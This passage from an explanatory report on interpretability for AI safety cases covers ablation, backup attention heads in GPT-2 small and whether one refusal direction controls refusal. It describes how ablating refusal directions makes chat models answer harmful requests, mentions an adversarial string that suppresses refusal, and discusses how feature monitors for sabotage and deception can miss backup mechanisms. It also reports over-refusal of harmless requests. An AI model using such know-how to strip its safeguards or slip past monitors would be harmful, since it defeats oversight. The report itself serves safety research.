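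Repair was weaker in larger models. After ablations of similar size, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of the lost lead, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered about a third. A component that seems dispensable in a small model may therefore matter more in a larger one, so a company should not assume that an ablation result for one model size holds for another.

Incomplete repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to know which components matter at all. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they stand out even when repair removes a good part of their measured effect. Components of borderline importance are easier to misjudge.

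A large direct effect with a small total effect can also mean that the component is irrelevant. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Six heads in the third layer removed about 91% of its output from the residual stream. The model correctly continued "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the first-layer head appeared to support that answer. But its apparent support stayed the same when the researchers gave the head input from unrelated text, so its output happened to point towards "bottom" and it could not have been using the prompt to choose the word.

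The reverse pattern, a small direct effect and a large total one, is common early in the network. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects even though these layers contributed almost nothing directly to the logits. The first head in the two-head mechanism for completing A B C A B is an example. Its direct effect is about zero, but ablating it removes the second head's contribution to the logit for C. A feature that represents a plan or an intention might well work this way, so a small direct effect is no evidence that such a feature is harmless.

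### Which effect answers which safety question

| Safety question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Will removing the component stop the behaviour in the deployed model? | The total effect, under the ablation that the company will deploy |
| What does the component itself add to the output in the intact model? | The direct effect, together with any later components that cancel it |
| Does the component work by supplying later components? | The indirect effect |
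| Does the rest of the model make up for the component's absence? | The total effect, compared with the effect when the compensating components stay at their intact values |
| Will a monitor on the component catch every case? | The component's activity whenever the behaviour occurs, since none of the three effects shows this |

When a company removes a feature before deployment, later components in the deployed model can compensate for the removal, so the total effect is the relevant measure for the company's safety claim. Suppose ablating feature F directly lowers the logit for a harmful action by 3, but later components raise it by 2. The total effect is −1, which may not be enough to prevent the action, and citing the direct effect of −3 would overstate the protection.

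If F adds 3 and another component would replace most of that after an ablation, F can still drive the behaviour in the intact model. A small total effect would not refute this explanation, but the company would need to show that the replacement was inactive before the ablation and that later components were not already cancelling F's contribution.

The direct effect is also of limited use for behaviours that unfold over many tokens, because it measures one component's effect on a single next token, while sabotage may consist of a long sequence of edits. A researcher could measure F's direct effect where a coding agent writes the faulty line, but if the agent settled on the fault hundreds of tokens earlier, the components that mattered most then have no direct effect on that line. The researcher can still measure the total effect by ablating F throughout the session and checking whether the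 finished code contains the fault.

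## Testing components together to find backups

A backup matters only when the component it replaces is missing, so finding one requires ablating at least two components at once. Researchers have studied backups most closely in GPT-2 small, on a task where they know the attention heads normally responsible for it and several that can take over.

### The indirect object identification task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The usual score is the answer margin, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

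GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of the 144 heads. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads use this information to turn later heads' attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. The three name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, labeled by layer and head number, counting from 0.

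When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. They then picked eight heads from those that now had the largest direct effects on the margin, excluding any they had already assigned to another group, and called them backup name movers. They describe the cut-off as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

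Gong and colleagues repeated the test with zero ablation on prompts where the intact margin was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Loss of margin, separate effects added up | Loss of margin, heads ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing the eleven components separately. Removing the backups lowered the margin by 0.30 with the name movers in place and by 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28) without them.

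Even these eleven heads are not jointly necessary for the task. Without them, GPT-2 small still had about half its margin and 71% accuracy.

The eight backups also account for only about half of the compensation. The name movers contributed 2.52 directly to the margin before they were removed. After their removal, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Some of this second gain probably came from the negative name movers, since Wang and colleagues found that these heads pushed against the right answer less after the ablation and that one began to push toward it.

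### Noising and denoising

Ablating one head at a time misses this redundancy, but patching can reveal some of it. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run and tests whether the behaviour survives without the clean value. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and tests whether that value alone restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that noising finds both inputs of an AND circuit in a single pass, while denoising finds both inputs of an OR circuit. They give redundant backup heads as an example of parallel structure that denoising is better at finding.

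Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive exactly how the two results differ. Their corrupted prompts replace the names with three unrelated ones, as in "After Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a book to", so that no name repeats. Let Y(p, c) be the output when the model runs on prompt p and the component has its value from prompt c, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Later components respond freely. Y(1, 0) is then the noised run and Y(0, 1) the denoised run, and the effects are

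denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = PIE

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = PIE + INT

PDE = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

effect of the whole prompt = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = PIE + PDE + INT

PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the change when only the component gets its clean value. PDE, the pure direct effect, is the change when everything except the component gets the clean prompt. INT, the interaction effect, is the prompt's effect minus the sum of PIE and PDE.

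In the toy OR and AND circuits, suppose inputs A and B are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted one. Patching A gives these values.

| Circuit | Y(1, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(0, 0) | PIE | PDE | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR circuit, A can produce the output alone, but the negative interaction cancels this effect, so noising A has no effect. In the AND circuit, the whole effect comes from the interaction, so denoising A alone has no effect. The three terms add up to 1 in both circuits.

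Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Helps locate the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

L9H9 resembles an input to an OR circuit. Restoring it in a corrupted run raises the margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the margin by only 0.294. The noising result for L9H6, a name mover, is even more misleading, since corrupting that head slightly raises the margin. L9H6 ranks 142nd of all 144 heads by noising effect.

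Denoising alone would miss other heads. L5H5 resembles an input to an AND circuit because its information about the repeated name is useful only when other heads supply the rest. Nine heads in the full circuit detect the repetition or help to do so. All nine are among the top 26 by noising effect, but only L5H5 is among the top 26 by PIE.

The interaction effect also depends on the pair of prompts. If δ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, β is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and K is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the range in question, then

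|INT| ≤ ‖δ‖ × ‖β‖ × K

The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are very similar, and zero when the later layers are linear over that range. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. So a small interaction on one pair of similar prompts is weak evidence that a component has no backup.

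Some test beds for circuit-finding methods contain little interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small transformers compiled from known programs and found that 99 had essentially no interaction anywhere. A method can do well on those models without having to find a backup.

### What "direct effect" means here

The pure direct effect is how much changing the prompt affects the output through paths that bypass the component. In the previous section, "direct effect" instead meant a component's own effect on the output with later components held at their original values. The noising effect corresponds to that section's total effect, with the sign reversed.

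The terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause acts through something in between. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect their recovery. The drug's direct effect is its effect on recovery when patients take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. In a patching experiment, the prompt corresponds to the drug and the component to the aspirin.

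Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's direct effect is zero because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the pure indirect effect is zero too, and the patient's whole recovery is an interaction effect, as in the AND circuit.

### Conditional co-ablation

A negative interaction effect suggests that something else in the model overlaps with a head, but it does not identify what. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find the other components. The procedure has five steps:

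1. Choose a first set S of components to remove, such as the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate each other head u separately and measure how much the output changes.
3. Ablate S and record the output as a new reference.
4. Ablate S and u together, for each u, and measure the change from this reference.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

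The score is thus the growth in a head's effect once S is gone:

score(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u in the intact model)

E measures the size of a change over the whole vocabulary. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i and pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, then

E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

Subtracting the average v̄ removes any shift that all the logits share, because such a shift doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and removing u after S changes the first token's logit by 1. Then v̄ is 0.8 and E is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If E was 0.01 in the intact model, u's score is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

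The comparison is needed because a dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model. In the example that Gong and colleagues use to prove this, q is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is absent, b is the backup's activation, and together they contribute

q + (1 − q)b

to a logit. While q is 1, the contribution is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and so does adjusting it slightly. A component with the same activation and no connection to the output would give identical measurements. Once q is 0, the contribution equals b, and ablating the backup removes all of it.

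For inputs of 0 and 1, this formula is equivalent to the OR circuit. Denoising could therefore find this backup if the corrupted prompt switches off both S and b. It would usually miss a backup that stays inactive until S fails, because the clean run has no active value to copy from that backup.

### How well the method recovers known backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether their ranking put the eight documented backups above GPT-2 small's other heads. Their recovery score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, and ordinary single ablation scored 0.603. Measuring each head's effect after removing S, without subtracting its effect in the intact model, scored 0.758.

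Despite its high recovery score, the method produced a fairly mixed shortlist. Only four of the eight documented backups were among its top eight heads, and six were in the top 20.

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would produce the same ranking. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and change in the overall output. With these sets as S, the recovery score was about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Normalisation doesn't explain the name movers' result, since holding the rescaling factors fixed raised their score to 0.983.

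The evaluation could also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, which could favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads using attention patterns, weights and contributions in the intact model. Their method scored 0.983 on this set.

They also checked that the top eight heads in their ranking contribute to the repair. After ablating the name movers, they froze these heads at their outputs from the intact model so that the heads could not respond to the ablation. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and an average of 0.27 for eight random heads.

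The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, Gong and colleagues compared each head's score with how much it contributed to the repair on new prompts. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the selected heads along with the main ones did more damage than removing random heads. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.7 times that of random heads, but it was 6.9 times for heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model.

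The main limit of the method is that the analyst must supply the first set of components, which here is the name movers. A partial set can be enough, since supplying only one of the three name movers still gave a recovery score of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads lowered the score more, to 0.74. A company that already suspects that a particular feature F drives sabotage can use F as the first set, but a company without such a hypothesis cannot apply the method.

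The method can also miss a backup that has its own backup. Suppose any one of A, B and C is enough to produce a behaviour. With A as the first set, removing only B or only C changes nothing because the other remains. Both score zero, although together they fully replace A.

### Which heads are the backups?

Gong and colleagues use all eight documented heads as their standard for a backup, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that some of them do not behave like backups. They measured how much noising each head changed the margin in the intact model, and then how much that effect changed when they also noised the three name movers.

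| Head | Behaviour described by Wang and colleagues | Noising effect in the intact model | Change once the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Attends to both names | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Attends to both names | 0.045 | +0.066 |
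| L11H2 | Attends mainly to "John" | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| L9H7 | Attends mainly to "John" | 0.336 | +0.028 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely change their effect when the name movers are removed. L10H10 and L10H1 add about 0.11 to the margin with or without the name movers, which makes them contributors rather than backups by this measure. Wang and colleagues' selection could include such heads because it was based on the size of each head's effect after the removal, not on how much that effect had grown.

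The two 2026 papers disagree about at least one head. Gong and colleagues ranked six of the eight heads in their top 20, but at most five grew noticeably in the table above, so at least one of the three unresponsive heads must have ranked highly in conditional co-ablation. When Gong and colleagues divided the two effects instead of subtracting them, all eight heads were in the top 20.

Different ablation methods might explain the disagreement. Gong and colleagues normally set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from prompts with three unrelated names. A name mover with a value from such a prompt may still promote some name, whereas a zeroed one promotes nothing, and later heads might respond differently to the two. Gong and colleagues' method was also robust to averages, values from other prompts and random noise, with recovery scores of 0.961 to 0.974. But they based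 all of these replacements on ordinary prompts for the task, in which a name repeats, so they did not test the replacement that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

The choice of output measure is a better-supported explanation. Conditional co-ablation counts changes anywhere in the vocabulary and ignores their sign, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues count only changes in the margin between the two names. Gong and colleagues found that, for each of the eight heads, less than 1% of the effect in their measure lay along this margin. A head could, for example, respond strongly to the loss of the name movers by raising both names equally, which would leave the margin unchanged. Sign also matters. L11H2 switches from reducing the margin to increasing it, but the size of its effect falls from 0.36 to 0.24, so a score that measured only the margin and ignored sign would show a decrease.

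The two sets of averages for the margin are compatible. Gong and colleagues found that the average loss from removing one of the eight heads rose from 0.046 to 0.102 once the name movers were also removed. The changes in the table average 0.13, even though three of them are close to zero. Settling which heads are backups would require both measures for each head under both kinds of ablation.

Tests for backups in a safety argument therefore need to measure the behaviour the argument is about. After an ablation, a head that changes the model's wording may count as a backup on a score of the whole output, even if it has no effect on whether the model commits sabotage.

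### The cost of searching all combinations

The joint effect of ablating several components is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross-interaction for every group of two or more. For two components,

cross-interaction = joint effect − effect of A − effect of B

In the toy circuits, its sign is the opposite of INT's. It is +1 in the OR circuit, where only removing both inputs does damage, and −1 in the AND circuit.

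The eleven name movers and backups have 2,036 such groups. Their cross-interactions add up to 1.30 − 0.67 = 0.63. A single joint ablation gives this total, but not how it divides among the groups. Conditional co-ablation uses the same shortcut, because ablating S changes a head's effect by the sum of all the cross-interactions that link the head to any part of S. Testing 141 candidates this way takes 283 ablated runs per prompt, while measuring every pairing of a candidate with a name mover would take 567 and still omit the larger groups.

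Without a first set, the number of combinations grows very quickly.

| Model | Heads | Pairs | Groups of three | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | About 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | 178,433,024 | About 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Conditional co-ablation on Llama 3.1 8B involves about 2,050 ablations, which Gong and colleagues ran with 48 prompts in six minutes on one GPU. At that speed, testing every pair of heads would take about a day, and testing every group of three would take about a year. There are far more neurons and sparse autoencoder directions than heads, so testing even pairs of them may be impractical.

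Testing a sample of combinations takes less compute than testing them all but can give false reassurance. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26 heads included everything GPT-2 small uses for the task. They removed the same subset of these heads from the isolated circuit and from the whole model, and compared the margins. A large difference would mean that heads outside the circuit contributed to the task. There are about 67 million subsets, so they tried three ways of choosing them. Random subsets and whole groups, such as all the name movers, gave small differences. A greedy search, which added heads to the subset one by one to make the difference as large as possible, found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact margin.

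Ablating more components does not always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. A search that stops as soon as the damage stops growing could therefore stop too early.

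To keep the search practical, researchers can test only groups of components they have some reason to suspect. Activity in the intact model can help them choose candidates. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, and got a recovery score of 0.93. But components that are active together don't necessarily replace each other, so researchers still have to confirm each candidate with joint ablation.

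The same approach has found overlap in another task. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated two early MLP layers and measured how much less the model favoured later years over earlier ones. Ablating the layers separately reduced this preference by 0.374 and 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, more than the separate drops combined, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

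### When a search finds no backup

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for backup circuits that found none. The study had identified circuits in four models that handle the distinction between living and non-living things. It removed each circuit's connections from the model's graph and ran the same circuit-finding method on what remained. In all four models, the connections that the second search selected reproduced almost none of the behaviour.

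This is evidence against a second compact circuit that the same method could find on the same kind of prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* notes that a backup might still appear with a different objective or dataset, or might be spread over many more connections. Such a search also needs to score the remaining connections while the first circuit is ablated, because scores from the intact model can miss dormant backups.

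How much a failed search for backups matters depends on the result of the first ablation. If ablating feature F stops sabotage in every test scenario, no backup took over from F in those scenarios, so searching for one there adds little. Other prompts may still activate another route to sabotage.

If ablating F leaves sabotage unchanged, the search for backups matters more. Finding none makes it more likely that F is irrelevant, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to find a backup if one existed. The company can estimate that likelihood by running the same search on a model with known backups. On GPT-2 small, for example, checking only the top 20 heads from conditional co-ablation would have missed two of the eight documented backup heads.

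## Worked example: is refusal controlled by a single direction?

Several research groups have run both ablation and steering tests on the refusal of harmful requests. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers narrowed the claim that a single direction controls refusal as they tested other directions and other kinds of prompt.

### One direction that passes both tests

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they found one direction, ablated it at every layer on 100 harmful instructions, and added it at a single layer on 100 harmless ones. They concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

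The refusal score is the share of responses that contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and the safety score is the share that a classifier judged safe. In Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 95% to 1% and the safety score from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the ablated model's responses were therefore judged safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one ablated Llama model explained that there is none.

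General damage to the models does not explain the result. Across the 13 models, ablation lowered scores on most standard benchmarks by less than one percentage point on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where every model lost 1.0 to 5.9 points.

Strictly, one remaining refusal in 100 means that the direction is not necessary, although phrase matching can miscount a response. A more serious limit is that ablation worked much less well on Llama 2 when the prompts included a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's request. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the ablated Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without its default system prompt but to only 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Llama 2's system prompt asks for safe answers, but adding the same text to two Qwen models barely changed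 their results. So in Llama 2, something other than this direction can prevent harmful answers when the system prompt is present.

The way Arditi and colleagues chose the direction also limits the conclusion. They computed a candidate for each layer and several token positions, then picked one that passed both tests on a small validation set, without looking for a second. They then tested it on new prompts and showed that at least one such direction exists, which is why they call the work an "existence proof".

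The bar for sufficiency at this stage was low. A candidate direction passed if adding it made a typical refusal opening more likely than not, on average. The direction for Llama 3 8B passed easily, with average log-odds of 7.7. The one for Llama 3 70B had log-odds of 0.126, or a probability of about 53%.

There is some evidence that unmodified models use the direction. In Qwen 1.8B, its activation was high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. Adding a particular string of nonsense text to the harmful requests made the model comply and reduced the activation to about the level seen on harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. That test covered one model and one string. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

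### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for further directions in seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used an optimiser, rather than the difference between two average activations, to find directions that pass both tests and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, their cone contains b₁, b₂ and everything between them, such as 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. To check each cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random, ablated each one, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

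In cones with more dimensions, the weakest directions were much less effective, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

Two perpendicular directions can both pass the ablation test because they can still be causally connected. Ablating b₁ leaves the activation's strength along b₂ unchanged at that layer, but later layers can use b₁ to compute b₂, so the ablation may weaken b₂ there and prevent refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested a pair of perpendicular refusal directions on 128 harmful prompts and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

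They then set a stricter standard, under which two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. The optimiser found several directions that nearly met this standard and still affected refusal, but their effects were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the first of them produced harmful answers about 36% of the time, compared with 79% for a difference of averages and 2.5% with no ablation. Ablating more of them together raised the rate steadily, and four were enough to exceed the difference of averages. Each independent direction therefore seems to contribute to refusal.

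The evidence that these directions belong to separate mechanisms is weaker. The optimiser trained every direction to reproduce the same target responses, which came from models with a difference of averages ablated or added. An optimiser can also find directions that work through a mechanism the model does not normally use, as in the interpretability illusion. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether ordinary input could affect the first independent direction by searching for text that would suppress it. The model complied with 36% of harmful requests that included the text they found. But the search also rewarded text for making the model comply, so suppressing the direction may not have caused the compliance.

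The addition and ablation tests can give very different results for the same direction. In one of their control experiments on Llama 3 8B, they trained a direction only to induce refusal when added. Ablating it produced harmful answers about 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for directions trained both to induce refusal when added and to remove it when ablated.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

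Chat models also decline many requests that are not harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content rules. Four concern requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The last is the mistaken refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs.

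The direction for each kind of refusal was the difference between averages over 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that do not. The cosine similarity between two of these directions in Gemma was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling error does not explain the differences, since directions from separate samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95. Subject matter alone does not explain them either, because each kind of refusal covered many topics.

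The directions looked much more alike when used for steering at a high strength. All 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared trade-off, in which adding any refusal direction increases both kinds of refusal. But rates so close to 100% can hide differences between the directions. At 30% of that strength, Gemma still refused 91–99% of the requests it should refuse, depending on the direction, but its refusal rate on requests it should answer ranged from 38% to 82%.

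The directions also changed how the models refused. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for hate speech, 72% cited harm or ethics.

The kinds of refusal differed more clearly under ablation. Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety direction in Gemma and tested the model on 47 requests of each kind, all of which it had refused before the ablation.

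| Kind of request | Refusals remaining in Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|
| Crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics | 0% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 4% |
| Professional advice | 6% |
| General safety, from two datasets | 11% and 15% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% |
| Requests with no determinate answer | 45% |
| Requests for abilities the model lacks | 45% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 45% |

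The safety direction is therefore not necessary for refusal in general. Llama and Qwen also kept refusing many of the requests in the last four rows, but their figures are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues selected prompts that Gemma refused.

They also ablated each of the 11 directions separately and measured the effect on refusals of all kinds. In Gemma, no single ablation removed more than about 14% of refusals, even though adding any one of the directions made the model refuse nearly everything. On these prompts, each direction was close to sufficient for refusal but far from necessary.

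Joad and colleagues report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen, and they interpret this as evidence of a shared component. Their appendix weakens that evidence because it attributes the same three figures to other ways of selecting prompts, which for Qwen meant using a single safety dataset. Directions computed from an even mixture removed an average of only 46%, 38% and 35% of refusals, respectively, over five random samples.

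The appendix also shows how much an ablation result can depend on how the direction is estimated. Two Gemma directions were estimated from the same safety dataset and the same number of prompts, but with different selection rules. Ablating one removed 2% of refusals and ablating the other removed 76%. A failed ablation of one estimated direction is therefore weak evidence that no single direction would work.

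### How many directions are needed at once

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures how many directions a researcher must use together to control refusal. It defines steering dimensionality as the number of directions at which control stops improving, both when adding the directions and when ablating them.

The study recorded the difference in activations for each of 200 pairs of prompts or responses in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, then used three statistical methods to summarise these differences with one, two, three or five directions. A test response counted as a success only if it showed the intended change and was still coherent.

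For refusals that come from safety training, the steering dimensionality was one, meaning a single direction worked about as well as a larger set in both models. The three statistical methods found different directions, which worked comparably well for all three methods in Qwen and for two of them in Llama.

A steering dimensionality of one is compatible with a five-dimensional cone. A steering dimensionality of one means that a researcher needs only one direction at a time to control the behaviour, and the cone can contain many directions that each do so.

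The result was different when the models were instructed to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Wang and colleagues could not reliably control this kind of refusal even with five directions. Ablation had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed some refusals but made many responses incoherent. Ablating the safety directions did little to stop these refusals either.

This failure does not prove that refusing on instruction requires more than five dimensions, because earlier activations might have given a more effective direction. The researchers estimated the directions for instructed refusal from activations at the end of a completed response, when the model had already refused or complied, whereas they estimated the safety directions from activations at the end of a request, just before the model answers.

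### Why one direction can pass while others exist

A direction can pass both tests without being the only one that does. In an AND circuit, for example, both inputs are necessary. There are three main candidate explanations for how the various refusal directions relate to each other.

**A shared core.** Suppose that every refusal depends on a core direction c, and that the direction for each kind of refusal is an equal mixture of c and a perpendicular direction s specific to that kind:

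d = (c + s)/√2

Any two such directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding either one increases the strength along c, so either can induce refusal. Suppose a different kind of request has activation 4c. Ablating d leaves 2c − 2s, so the strength along c falls from 4 to 2. If refusal requires a strength of 1, the model still refuses. Ablating c would stop every refusal.

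This reproduces the pattern in which adding a direction induces refusal but ablating it prevents little refusal. However, it also predicts that ablating d should stop refusals of the kind d corresponds to, since an activation of 4c + 4s would fall to zero. In Gemma, ablating the hate-speech direction removed only 0.6% of refusals across seven kinds of request, one of which was hate speech. Either Gemma is more complicated than this example, or the estimated direction misses what Gemma uses.

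Sparse autoencoders provide some further support for a shared core. At each of three layers, Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on benign ones. Any two kinds of refusal shared at least 731 of their top 1,000 features, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 61. Some of this overlap may arise because the researchers compared most kinds of refusal with the same pool of benign prompts.

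A model might represent harm along one direction, and a later layer might use it to compute a perpendicular direction that triggers refusal. Ablating either direction would stop refusal and adding either would induce it, so each would pass both tests. The perpendicular pair that Wollschläger and colleagues studied behaved similarly. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes related work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, models stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful.

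The representationally independent directions hardly affect one another, so such links cannot explain them. They are better explained as several partial contributors to refusal. Some refusal features may also act as backups. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Prakash and colleagues that some refusal features stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

The original ablation test was too narrow because all of its prompts requested harmful content. Such prompts usually trigger both a signal for harm and a signal for refusal, and ablating either could stop the refusal, so researchers can't tell from this test which one they removed. Requests that the model refuses for other reasons can separate the two. Ablating a safety direction in Gemma left between 34% and 45% of those refusals in place.

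The narrow test set is the most directly supported explanation for why the 2024 result does not extend to all refusals. Instructed refusals and Llama 2's system prompt also support this explanation. The narrow test set does not explain the cones, because Wollschläger and colleagues also tested harmful requests. Links between directions, together with several independent contributors, explain the cones better. A shared core is plausible, but the ablation evidence for it varies too much with the choice of prompts to be conclusive.

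### The claim the evidence supports

The strongest accurate claim is that, in each of the 13 chat models tested in 2024, ablating one particular direction at every layer prevented most refusals of plainly harmful requests made without a system prompt, and adding that direction made the model refuse harmless requests.

The evidence does not support the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Other directions also control the refusal of harmful requests, and models can refuse for other reasons when a safety direction is absent.

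## Stating and judging the claim in a safety case

The evidence on refusal supports a narrower claim than researchers first published. In a safety case, a similar overstatement could lead a company to deploy a model it should have held back. A hypothetical safety case that Anthropic published in 2024 contains a claim of this kind about sabotage, and readers soon disputed whether ablation could support it.

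### Anthropic's 2024 sketch

Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stronger safeguards at higher levels. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse imagined how a company might justify deploying a model at the fourth level. Such a model might be able to contribute to catastrophic cyberattacks or biological attacks, replicate itself in the real world, or carry out AI research without human help.

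In the interpretability sketch, the company uses a sparse autoencoder or a similar method to find features linked to deception, malign planning and harmful intent, and monitors them while the model works. Claim C1.1 is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering this monitor and a detailed analysis of the session. If the features of highest concern activate more than a few times in deployment, the company withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

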